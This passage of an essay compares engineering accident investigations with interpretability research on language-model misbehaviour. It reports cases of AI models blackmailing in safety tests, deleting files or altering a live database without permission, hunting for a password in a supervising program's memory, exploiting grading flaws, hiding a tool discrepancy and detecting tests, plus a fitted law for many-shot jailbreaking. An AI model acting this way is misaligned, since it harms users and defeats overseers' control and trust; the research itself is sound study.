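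Vidrine seems to have had doubts. He talked about the 1,400 psi for so long that the crew found it funny, and he insisted on the second test, on the kill line. When that line stayed at zero, everyone apparently accepted that the cement had held. As far as the investigators could tell, nobody called the engineers on shore to ask about the bladder effect. Shortly before 9 p.m. an engineer in Houston happened to call the rig, and Vidrine told him there had been a problem with the test but they had resolved it. The crew was already replacing the rest of the mud with seawater, and the well blew out that night, killing eleven men.

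### Signs of a misleading explanation

The O-ring account was far better than the bladder effect. The gas jets were real, the engineers had tested eroded rings, and their erosion limit held for every joint between cases that they inspected before the accident. An outside expert could have dismissed the bladder effect in one phone call, but would have agreed with much of what was in Thiokol's charts. The mistake was applying a result for rings that had sealed to rings that might not seal. A partial explanation of an AI model's behaviour, backed by real experiments, would be more like the O-ring account, and its faults would be just as hard to see.

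Still, the two explanations shared some features that people could have noticed at the time without knowing the right answer. Both came after the anomaly. Correct explanations of surprising events usually do too, so this proves little by itself, but it meant that both explanations still needed new evidence.

The best new evidence for an explanation comes from testing a risky prediction, one that would probably fail if the explanation were wrong. Nobody on the rig made one. "This happens all the time" is compatible with almost any gauge reading. The bladder effect implied that the pressure should disappear once the crew released it, and they had already seen that it didn't. Thiokol did make a risky prediction, but a ring that had eroded by 0.171 inches refuted it. NASA then restricted the limit to rings that seal. That would have been reasonable if engineers could have told in advance which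 rings would seal, but they couldn't.

No one properly tested either explanation against a rival. On the rig, the rival was that the cement was leaking, which would make the pressure return every time. The crew could have reopened the preventer, pumped the stray fluid out of the way and repeated the test. At NASA, the rival was that cold rings seal too slowly. NASA already had the flight records and could have checked this with one graph that included the undamaged flights.

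Finally, both explanations let people do what they already wanted to do. The Deepwater Horizon was due at another job, and its crew seem to have started from the belief that the cement was good. NASA was trying to reach 24 flights a year, and the House Committee on Science and Technology concluded that this pressure contributed directly to unsafe launches. A convenient explanation may be true, but people tend to accept it on less evidence. NASA had accepted the erosion limit on a margin of 5%. But when Thiokol's engineers advised against launching in the cold, NASA questioned the advice, and Thiokol's managers dropped it after the engineers could not prove that the launch would be unsafe.

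These signs come from two disasters, and many sound explanations probably share some of them. Still, an engineer who notices them has a reason to run another test before going ahead. At Macondo, another test would have taken some rig time.

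## Tracing a misbehaviour to features and circuits

Interpretability researchers have traced several kinds of misbehaviour to particular features, neurons or attention heads. In the better cases they also changed the suspected cause and saw the behaviour change, which nobody managed for the bladder effect. The accounts vary greatly in how much they leave unexplained.

### Invented answers about half-familiar names

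Language models sometimes make up facts about people when they should admit ignorance. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the cause in Anthropic's small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's MLPs with a substitute built from sparse features, which are easier to interpret, and traced which features raised or lowered which others on a given prompt.

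In their account, "can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the default and let the model answer. So the model could name Michael Jordan's sport but declined to name one for Michael Batkin, who is not a known athlete. When the researchers switched on the "known entity" features for Batkin, the model replied that he played chess.

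The anomaly occurs when the model recognises the name but lacks the fact. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had apparently activated the known-entity signal, which suppressed the default refusal even though the model had no correct title to give.

A developer can use this account to predict that questions about people the model has come across but knows little about are risky. It doesn't show how familiar a person must be for the signal to switch on, or how many such questions will produce an invented answer. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the stand-in, which only approximates the model, and got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

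### Repeating one word until the model breaks down

Some models, when asked to repeat one word many times, do so for a while and then switch to unrelated text. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that ChatGPT could recite passages from its training data after this switch. In 2025, Yona and colleagues traced the breakdown to attention sinks in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*.

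An attention sink is a token that attracts a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. In many models it is the first token of the text, which seems to give attention heads a harmless place to direct attention when nothing else is relevant. This requires the model to recognise the first token, which is easy because a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first one can attend only to itself. An early layer detects this, and certain neurons then give that token unusually large activations, which later heads detect in turn.

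A little arithmetic shows why repetition upsets this. An attention head's output is a weighted average of vectors, one from each token it attends to, and the weights add up to 1. In many current models a token's position affects only the weights. Suppose that a text consists of one opening token followed by many copies of the same word. At the last copy, the head's output is

$$\alpha_0 v_0 + (1-\alpha_0)\,v$$

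where $v_0$ comes from the opening token, $v$ comes from the repeated word, and $\alpha_0$ is the weight on the opening token. As the copies pile up, that weight generally shrinks and the output approaches $v$. But $v$ is exactly what the word would have produced if it had been the first token of the text. The neurons then treat the later copies as first tokens too, and sinks appear where the model doesn't normally have them.

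If this is right, exact repetition shouldn't be necessary. Any text that brings the average close enough to the same value should cause the same failure. This is a risky prediction, of a kind nobody on the Deepwater Horizon made. Yona and colleagues found such texts and also designed a targeted patch that fixed the failure without harming the model's general performance. The mechanism explains why the model loses its place, but it explains much less of what the model writes next, which determines whether the failure is a curiosity or a leak of private data.

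### Broad misalignment after narrow training

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is harder to explain than the repeated word because the training data and the bad answers have so little in common.

Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder to compare models before and after such fine-tuning. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe the method. The researchers first listed the features whose activity differed most between the two models, then steered with each one and examined the answers. Steering tests whether a feature affects the misbehaviour, since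 fine-tuning can also cause large shifts in unrelated features.

Several of the features seemed to represent unpleasant character types. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the misalignment most strongly, and its activity could predict whether a fine-tuned model would be misaligned. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's normal behaviour. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* partly replicates the result in two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the features included ones for villains and gaslighting.

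OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the thousand features whose activity had fallen most during fine-tuning. Turning some of these back up also restored good behaviour, so the misalignment goes with a loss of activity in some features as well as a gain in others. This complicates the obvious reading that bad training data works by strengthening a single harmful feature. However, many of the features that were best at repairing a misaligned model had little power to make the original model misbehave when the researchers turned them down. Weakening these features may make the misbehaviour possible without being enough to cause it.

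Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working at Anthropic, studied the same anomaly through single neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) compares every neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, for models with emergent misalignment, models with planted triggers, and models that had picked up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had already acquired in the original training. This fits the persona account well, because fine-tuning on a few thousand lines of bad code would not have to create malice from nothing.

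Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The quick repair with a few hundred harmless examples might likewise leave a toxic persona hidden in the model.

The mechanism of emergent misalignment is therefore less settled than that of the repeated word. Steering changes the behaviour, so researchers have found real causes, but they describe them variously as features that become more active, features that become less active, and neurons that training reuses. These could be three descriptions of one mechanism or several causes acting together. The features by themselves also do not explain why training on insecure code should make a toxic persona more active when so much else about the code is ordinary.

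### How a natural language autoencoder works

In all these cases the researchers began with a well-defined anomaly and then had to interpret long lists of features. A natural language autoencoder is meant for an earlier stage, before anyone has a good hypothesis. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) and tried it during audits of unreleased models.

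An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation vector, slotted into its prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training adjusts both to reduce the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

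Here h is the original vector, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation $\bar{h}$, and 1 if it is always exactly right. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their reconstructions left 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained.

At first, copies of the model couldn't do this. The verbaliser had never been given an activation in place of a word, so it wrote nonsense. The researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and list what a language model would need to keep track of to continue them. They trained the verbaliser to write these summaries from the activations and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions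 that the reconstructor could accurately turn back into activations, with a penalty that kept the writing readable.

This procedure does not reward a description for being true. The two models could even have developed a private code that carried the information through odd word choices, whatever the words appeared to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

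### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early training versions had sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a prompt entirely in English. In one of these conversations, the NLA's descriptions repeatedly referred to a Russian speaker, starting before the user mentioned vodka, the only plausible clue. When the researchers changed the vodka to champagne, the model still answered in Russian.

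They then looked at five conversations in which the model switched into a different language. In each one, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. Such a strong fixation on so little evidence suggested a fault in the training data. Perhaps someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, which would teach a model to guess the user's "real" language from faint hints. The researchers later found training data of this kind.

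This is good evidence, and better than NASA's recalculated erosion, which had to match a result the engineers already knew. The descriptions led to a correct claim about files that nobody had yet examined for this fault. The most direct test would be to remove the data, retrain the model and see whether the switching stops.

Some misbehaviour is harder to trace to training data. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) investigated odd behaviour in Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. Gemini had learned partly by imitating answers from an earlier "teacher" model. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed both problems, but dropping the prompts altogether did not. Engels and Nanda concluded that the behaviour came largely from the teacher, though they still don't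 know which examples pass it on.

In another anomaly, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement. According to the NLA's descriptions, it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that figure afterwards. The researchers checked this with circuit tracing, which showed that features for "ends with 91" were already active on the original problem. The final answer drew on both numbers, but more on 491.

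The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. They may well be right, but the circuit tracing confirmed only where the number came from. Whether the model was being deceitful probably matters more to a developer, and the evidence on that is weaker than the evidence on the number's source.

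The NLA also helped the researchers investigate cases where the model kept giving a wrong answer that contradicted its own working. For example, it would answer 48 after its working had given 24 each time. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers, and they traced this behaviour to the training data too.

### Signs that a model is treating a prompt as a test

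A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and that the engineer is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not attempt blackmail. In one run, its written reasoning contained no suspicion that it was being tested, but the NLA's descriptions of that run included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

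No one can directly check what the model took the situation to be, so the researchers tested whether the NLA's readings changed as expected. They took descriptions at 50 random points in the model's response in each conversation and counted the conversation as "aware" if any description mentioned a test. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as aware, and both were about designing tests. More than 5% of conversations counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. Steering the model towards or away from test-related activity moved the readings in the expected direction, and rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the readings or left them unchanged.

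Still, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against taking a rate of 20% to mean that the model sees a 20% chance it is being tested. On the blackmail evaluation, the NLA found less awareness than the model had stated explicitly, apparently because it sampled only 50 points in a response thousands of tokens long. The rate is useful for comparing conditions, but an engineer couldn't yet set a threshold on it.

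The researchers also tested whether the NLA's descriptions captured the causes of the model's behaviour. They gave Opus 4.6 a formula that rewarded even numbers and then asked it for an odd one. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's description so that even numbers brought a penalty, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd numbers more often than steering in a random direction did. However, small changes to the prompt alter the behaviour, and the result does not seem to replicate through the public version of the model.

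### Confabulation

A substantial share of the claims in NLA descriptions are false, and that share stays about the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this by running the NLA on ordinary text and having another model check each claim against the text. The false claims were usually close to the truth. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA might name a specific chronicle that the passage never mentions.

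Claims about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description worsens the reconstructor's output more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether any single claim is true.

All these measurements concern the text in front of the model, which anyone can read. Users of an NLA mostly want to know about the model's unspoken reasoning, where there is nothing to check the descriptions against, and the error rate there could be higher or lower. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay critical of recent trends in the field, argues that NLAs can hallucinate the thinking that people want them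 to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description.

It is also hard to interpret the absence of something from an NLA's explanations. The researchers had AI agents audit a model that Marks and colleagues had deliberately trained to exploit errors in its own grading system. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause even without the training data, while a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help the agents that had one. But the explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer of the same model did not mention the grading system, although they often mentioned particular habits that resulted. Some things, such as the trigger for a planted behaviour, may be impossible to put into words from the activations.

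The Opus 4.6 diagnoses are convincing where evidence from outside the NLA confirmed them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the NLA's descriptions to form hypotheses and slower methods to test them. Anthropic has since used NLAs on real incidents, where there is more pressure for a quick answer. The subtitle of Anthropic's introduction for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", a somewhat stronger claim than the paper makes.

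### The case against compact mechanisms

All this work assumes that people can describe the cause of a misbehaviour in a few sentences. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott say this is unlikely for large models. A leading model's parameters take up terabytes, but a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If such an explanation existed, they argue, developers might have been able to build a vastly simpler model instead. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

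Researchers can always shorten an explanation by leaving out exceptions to the main patterns, but Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle these exceptions, and that they are often where the danger is. They would rather study AI as meteorologists study weather, through large-scale patterns. They favour representation engineering, which works with activity spread across many neurons.

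Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. Researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that appeared to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded to another kind. A DeepMind team spent months finding the components behind a single task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns from a decade of such work as "roughly nonexistent".

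That verdict is now too harsh. Anthropic found a fault in its training data with the help of an NLA, and the repeated-word patch works. Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly answer that an NLA is no evidence for compact mechanisms, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves call it non-mechanistic. The toxic persona is also a direction in activation space, close to what representation engineers study. Part of this dispute is about which research counts as mechanistic interpretability.

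### The pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, had been among those trying to reverse-engineer whole models. In December 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would instead choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress on "proxy tasks", concrete tests that stand in for the real goal. The team would try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and develop complicated ones only if those failed. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cited Anthropic's study of test awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where plain steering worked better than more elaborate techniques.

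In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda argued that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be a real help, as long as other safety methods fill the gaps. This is reasonable for monitoring, where one imperfect detector can catch what another misses. It is less reassuring for predicting when a particular anomaly will return, because the anomaly might depend on the concepts that were missed.

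One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to supply one beforehand. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability methods must keep beating simpler methods on useful tasks, the work that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not it produced any understanding. A failure physics needs both a measurable task and understanding. Paris had a measured quantity to predict, which resembles a proxy task, but he also had an account of stress at the crack tip, which engineers could use to judge where the laboratory results would carry over.

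### Whether neurons were readable all along

In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on single neurons too early. It had done so because of superposition, the hypothesis that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, had helped to establish that hypothesis but withdrew it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026.

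He thinks neurons looked messy because of old network designs and weak tools. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, an early image model, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. In a version with later design improvements but the same size and training data, he finds 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job (counting positive and negative activations separately) and another 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand 2 to 4%.

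Cammarata thinks that a neuron's seemingly unrelated responses often developed from a single one. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls all this a working hypothesis and warns that his percentages depend on how one decides whether a neuron has one function or two.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea more formally on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, a second model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Activity simulated from the descriptions undid 73% of the repairable damage from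 removing a neuron.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports a more modest version. It examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one of the Gospels. The link is the name "John", which the neuron adds to the output in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. But making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Most of them were related to the fact, so a person could read the mechanism despite its size.

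Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarises Cammarata's essay sympathetically but calls its most optimistic version "highly speculative". A more specific reason for caution is that distinguishing the passages that most activate a neuron from random text is a fairly easy test, and much harder ones are possible. Another is that Tigges and colleagues found their descriptions work best where a neuron fires strongly. Weak activations matter little on average, but an anomaly is by definition not an average case, so an engineer would want to know whether the discarded 92% matters as little in anomalies.

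Even perfect descriptions of the neurons would give only a list of parts. Biologists could see cells under a microscope and still had to work out how cells make proteins. The neuron results weaken one argument against finding mechanisms, that the natural units of a network are unreadable. They have less bearing on the way many of those units combine to produce a given failure.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim at fully understanding how its models work. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a substantial shift over the previous year. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside some basic science. One reason Lindsey gives is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden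 actions, and people want to know why. Another is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so reading their output reveals less.

### Explaining one failure without explaining the whole model

A team that investigates the root cause of a failure assumes it can explain that failure without explaining everything else the model does. The compression argument, as Hendrycks and Hiscott state it, doesn't rule this out. They compare the size of an explanation with the size of the whole model, but a developer investigating an anomaly needs to explain only a small part of the model's behaviour.

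*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines an explanation as faithful over a particular distribution of inputs if its intermediate steps closely match the model's activations on those inputs. Matching the outputs alone is not enough. The distribution can be as narrow as texts in which one word repeats. The attention-sink account fits in a paragraph, but that doesn't mean anyone could have built the model from a paragraph, because nearly all of the parameters deal with other texts.

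An explanation tested on a narrow distribution supports only a narrow guarantee. The Chinchilla team's account held for one task format and weakened when the format changed. A developer will also want to know about prompts that nobody has sent yet, and the explanation won't cover them if the anomaly has a different cause there. Claiming that a model has no other dangerous failures would require something much closer to a full explanation. The compression argument and the point about rare cases still largely apply to an explanation of that kind.

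Some failures may have no compact cause. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on a conjecture, which they call explanatory optimism, that people can understand the algorithms networks use to generalise. Relying on this conjecture may be a mistake for anomalies, because a model often goes wrong where it has not learned a general method. There it may be using memorised answers or, in their words, "bags of faulty heuristics", and a description of many unrelated rules of thumb can't be shortened much. The repeated-word failure was tractable partly because it came from a simple mechanism operating outside its normal conditions.

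Another difficulty is that a mechanism can be simple even when the conditions that trigger it are complicated. The known-entity mechanism can be explained in three sentences, but whether its signal fires for a given name depends on everything the model has learned about that person and everyone with a similar name, which is too much to summarise in a paragraph. The load on an aircraft wing is just as complicated, since it depends on the weather, the cargo and the pilot, so engineers measure it with a strain gauge on the wing instead of trying to derive it.

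## Measuring an internal driver of misbehaviour

For an AI model, the counterpart of a strain-gauge reading would be an internal driver, a quantity inside the model that affects how often it misbehaves. To establish that a quantity is a driver, researchers have to show that changing it changes the rate of misbehaviour, and that the two vary together in the same way when nobody intervenes.

### How a dose-response experiment works

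Pharmacologists test a drug by giving it at several doses and plotting the response against the dose. Interpretability researchers can do the same with steering. They pick the direction for some trait and add different multiples of it to the residual stream:

$$h \leftarrow h + s\,v$$

Here h is the residual stream, v is the direction and s is the steering strength, or dose. At each value of s, including negative ones, the researchers run the model many times and record how often it misbehaves. They should repeat this with random directions of the same length, because a strong enough push in any direction disturbs a model. They should also check that the output still makes sense, since a model that writes gibberish will show a low rate of blackmail.

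Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what the curve should look like in a simplified language model. In that model, steering changes the probability of the next token z as follows:

$$p_s(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{sM(z)}}{\sum_w p_0(w)\,e^{sM(w)}}$$

where $p_0$ is the probability without steering and M(z) measures how much more likely the token is after texts with the trait than after texts without it. As s grows, the tokens with the highest M crowd out the rest. A token with a fairly high M gains at first and then loses to tokens with a higher one, so its probability rises to a peak and falls again. Taken together, the tokens that express the trait follow an S-shaped curve. Little happens at low strengths, then the trait appears quickly, then it levels off.

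They tested this on eleven language models, with concepts that included evil, lying and sycophancy. At each steering strength they sampled 32 responses to each of 12 prompts, and another model judged whether the concept was present. Most of the curves were S-shaped. The exceptions were partly due to runs in which punctuation marks had become the most likely tokens and the text was incoherent. Steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, and the theory predicts that, at small strengths, this loss grows with the square of the strength.

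### Emotion directions and destructive actions

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations on stories whose characters felt particular emotions, and derived a direction for each emotion from those activations. As most people would have guessed, steering the model towards desperation made it more likely to blackmail people and to exploit flaws in how its tasks were graded, and steering it towards calm made both less likely.

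Anthropic applied the same method to early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and reported the results in the model's system card. In coding sessions, these versions sometimes took irreversible actions without permission, such as deleting files, overwriting another programmer's work, or changing a live database when the user had only asked what was wrong with it. The researchers took transcripts of real internal sessions, cut them off just before the destructive step, and had the model continue from there.

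Contrary to what the blackmail result would suggest, steering towards peaceful and relaxed states made destructive actions more common here, while steering towards frustration, paranoia, or traits such as perfectionism and caution made them rarer. The link seems to be deliberation. The model was less likely to do damage when it wrote out its reasoning before acting, and steering towards positive emotions made it skip that step more often. This change in deliberation was measured, but Anthropic's comparison to people, who tend to brood and feel less able to act when they are in a bad mood, is a guess.

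The researchers also looked at sessions without any steering. The positive emotion directions were more active in the steps before a destructive action than before the model stopped to think, while the directions for negative emotions and careful traits were less active. This makes the emotion directions a reasonable candidate for an internal driver, because their natural variation matches the effect of steering. However, the published result is a difference between positive and negative steering, averaged over groups of directions. It shows whether steering raises or lowers misbehaviour, but not how the effect changes with steering strength, so nobody could use it to calculate a rate.

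The two sets of results are compatible, since they come from different models and different kinds of misbehaviour. Blackmail takes some planning, whereas deleting the wrong files may only take carelessness, so calm could plausibly reduce one and increase the other. But a developer who knew only about the blackmail results might have calmed a coding agent to make it safer, and had more deleted files as a result. The intuitive explanation about desperation was right about the blackmail case, but it didn't show where it would stop applying, which was also the problem with Thiokol's erosion limit.

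### When more of a feature means less of the behaviour

In another session in the system card, the model needed a password to sign a piece of code and did not have it. When it reported this, the user replied that the model had managed before. The model searched the file system for the password, then tried to extract it from the memory of the program supervising the model. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search.

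Anthropic found that strengthening this feature strongly suppressed the search, because the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. This is the opposite of the obvious prediction, that the model would search harder. Weakening the feature also suppressed the search, but the model then carried on with the task by ordinary means, without considering the supervisor's memory. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made the misbehaviour more common and further strengthening made it rarer again.

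Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad, so a small amount of it introduces the idea of the action and a large amount triggers refusal. In support of this, the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature are all negative, but their similarity to it is at most 0.13, where 1 means the same direction.

In the Paris law, a larger ΔK always means faster crack growth, so an engineer who measures a higher ΔK knows that the part is in more danger. But a developer who saw the risky-code feature rise could not tell from that alone whether the model was about to do something reckless or refuse. A law could still include the feature, but it would need a second variable to separate the two cases.

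### Choosing the right feature

Even the sign of an effect is useful only if researchers have the right feature, and a feature's label is a poor guide to whether they do. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner describe two features that both seemed to represent the colour green. Both were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass, but only one affected the answer. Inhibiting it changed "Green" to "Red". The other turned out to concern the numerical codes for green in web pages, and inhibiting it changed the answer to a question about those codes.

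The researchers could tell the two apart by looking at which later features each one fed into. To see whether this worked more widely, they assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one in each group that affected the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored it by the rank of the correct one:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{rank} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

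A perfect ranking scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5 on average. Given only the texts that most activated each feature, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Given the later features and the output tokens each feature promotes, it scored 0.355. In a group of five, the correct feature's average position improves from about 2.8 to about 2.4.

They then steered Claude Haiku 4.5 with several features related to desperation in Anthropic's blackmail test. Haiku usually recognises the test and refuses. One feature made it blackmail, and the others had no effect. The one that worked fed into features for acting on desperation, while the rest fed into features for discussing it. A monitor built on the wrong "desperation" feature could therefore have tracked something with no influence on the behaviour.

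### Internal shifts during fine-tuning

Researchers can use fine-tuning to test a driver without steering. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built directions for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They fine-tuned two small open models on a range of datasets, then compared how far each model's activations had moved along each direction with how strongly the corresponding trait showed in its answers. The correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97.

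This is impressive, but two details weaken it as evidence for a driver specific to each trait. Movement along one trait's direction also correlated with the other traits (0.34 to 0.86), so the directions partly measure a general change for the worse. Many of the datasets were also made to bring out the traits, which spreads the models over a wide range and makes a high correlation easier to get. A developer fine-tuning a model for customer service would work within a small part of that range.

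Ordinary fine-tuning has less consistent effects. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B-it with the originals. In many categories of misbehaviour the average model became riskier, but the differences between models were often larger than the average change. The two families could move in opposite directions within the same category. A developer therefore couldn't rely on a general figure for how much fine-tuning harms a model. This variation is a good reason to have an internal measurement, though its calibration might also differ from model to model.

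The toxic persona feature is better supported than most candidates. Wang and colleagues trained models on different mixes of correct and incorrect data and found that the feature's activity rose with the share of incorrect data, starting from as little as 5%. When they retrained misaligned models on good data, its activity fell along with their misalignment scores. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of persona directions that exist in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Injecting these directions into the model before fine-tuning produced broad misalignment, which increased with the dose. Keeping them out of the activations during fine-tuning prevented the misalignment.

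*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that narrow fine-tuning shifts the model's activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. That would explain how misalignment spreads to unrelated prompts, though not necessarily what causes it in the first place.

### A fitted law with a crossover point

The nearest thing to a Paris law for misbehaviour comes from work on many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills the prompt with examples of bad answers until the model joins in. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combined such examples with steering. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say things that fitted personas such as a psychopath or a narcissist, and recorded the probability of a matching yes or no. The law they fitted is

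$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,s + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here p is the probability of an answer that matches the persona, s is the steering strength and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The constant b reflects how unlikely such an answer is without steering or examples, a is the effect of steering, and γ and α describe how the effect of the examples accumulates, with diminishing returns. Researchers fit all four constants to data, as engineers do with C and m.

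Bigelow and colleagues interpret this as a change of belief, in which each example is evidence that the persona is the right one to adopt, and steering changes how plausible the persona is at the start. The formula doesn't depend on this interpretation. It is useful because, like ΔK, it combines different influences in one number. Strong steering with few examples has the same effect as weak steering with many, provided the totals match.

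Suppose that b is −6, a is 2, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. With no steering and no examples, the model gives the bad answer about 0.25% of the time. The rate reaches 12% after 16 examples, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. The law gives the 50% point directly:

$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,s+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Steering with a strength of 1 brings the crossover forward to 16 examples, and steering with a strength of −1 delays it to 64.

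Bigelow and colleagues tested the law on steering strengths they had left out of the fit. Across five personas, the predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98, and the predicted and actual crossover points had a correlation of 0.97. This is a quantitative prediction of when a model will start to misbehave, so it is no longer true that nobody can make one.

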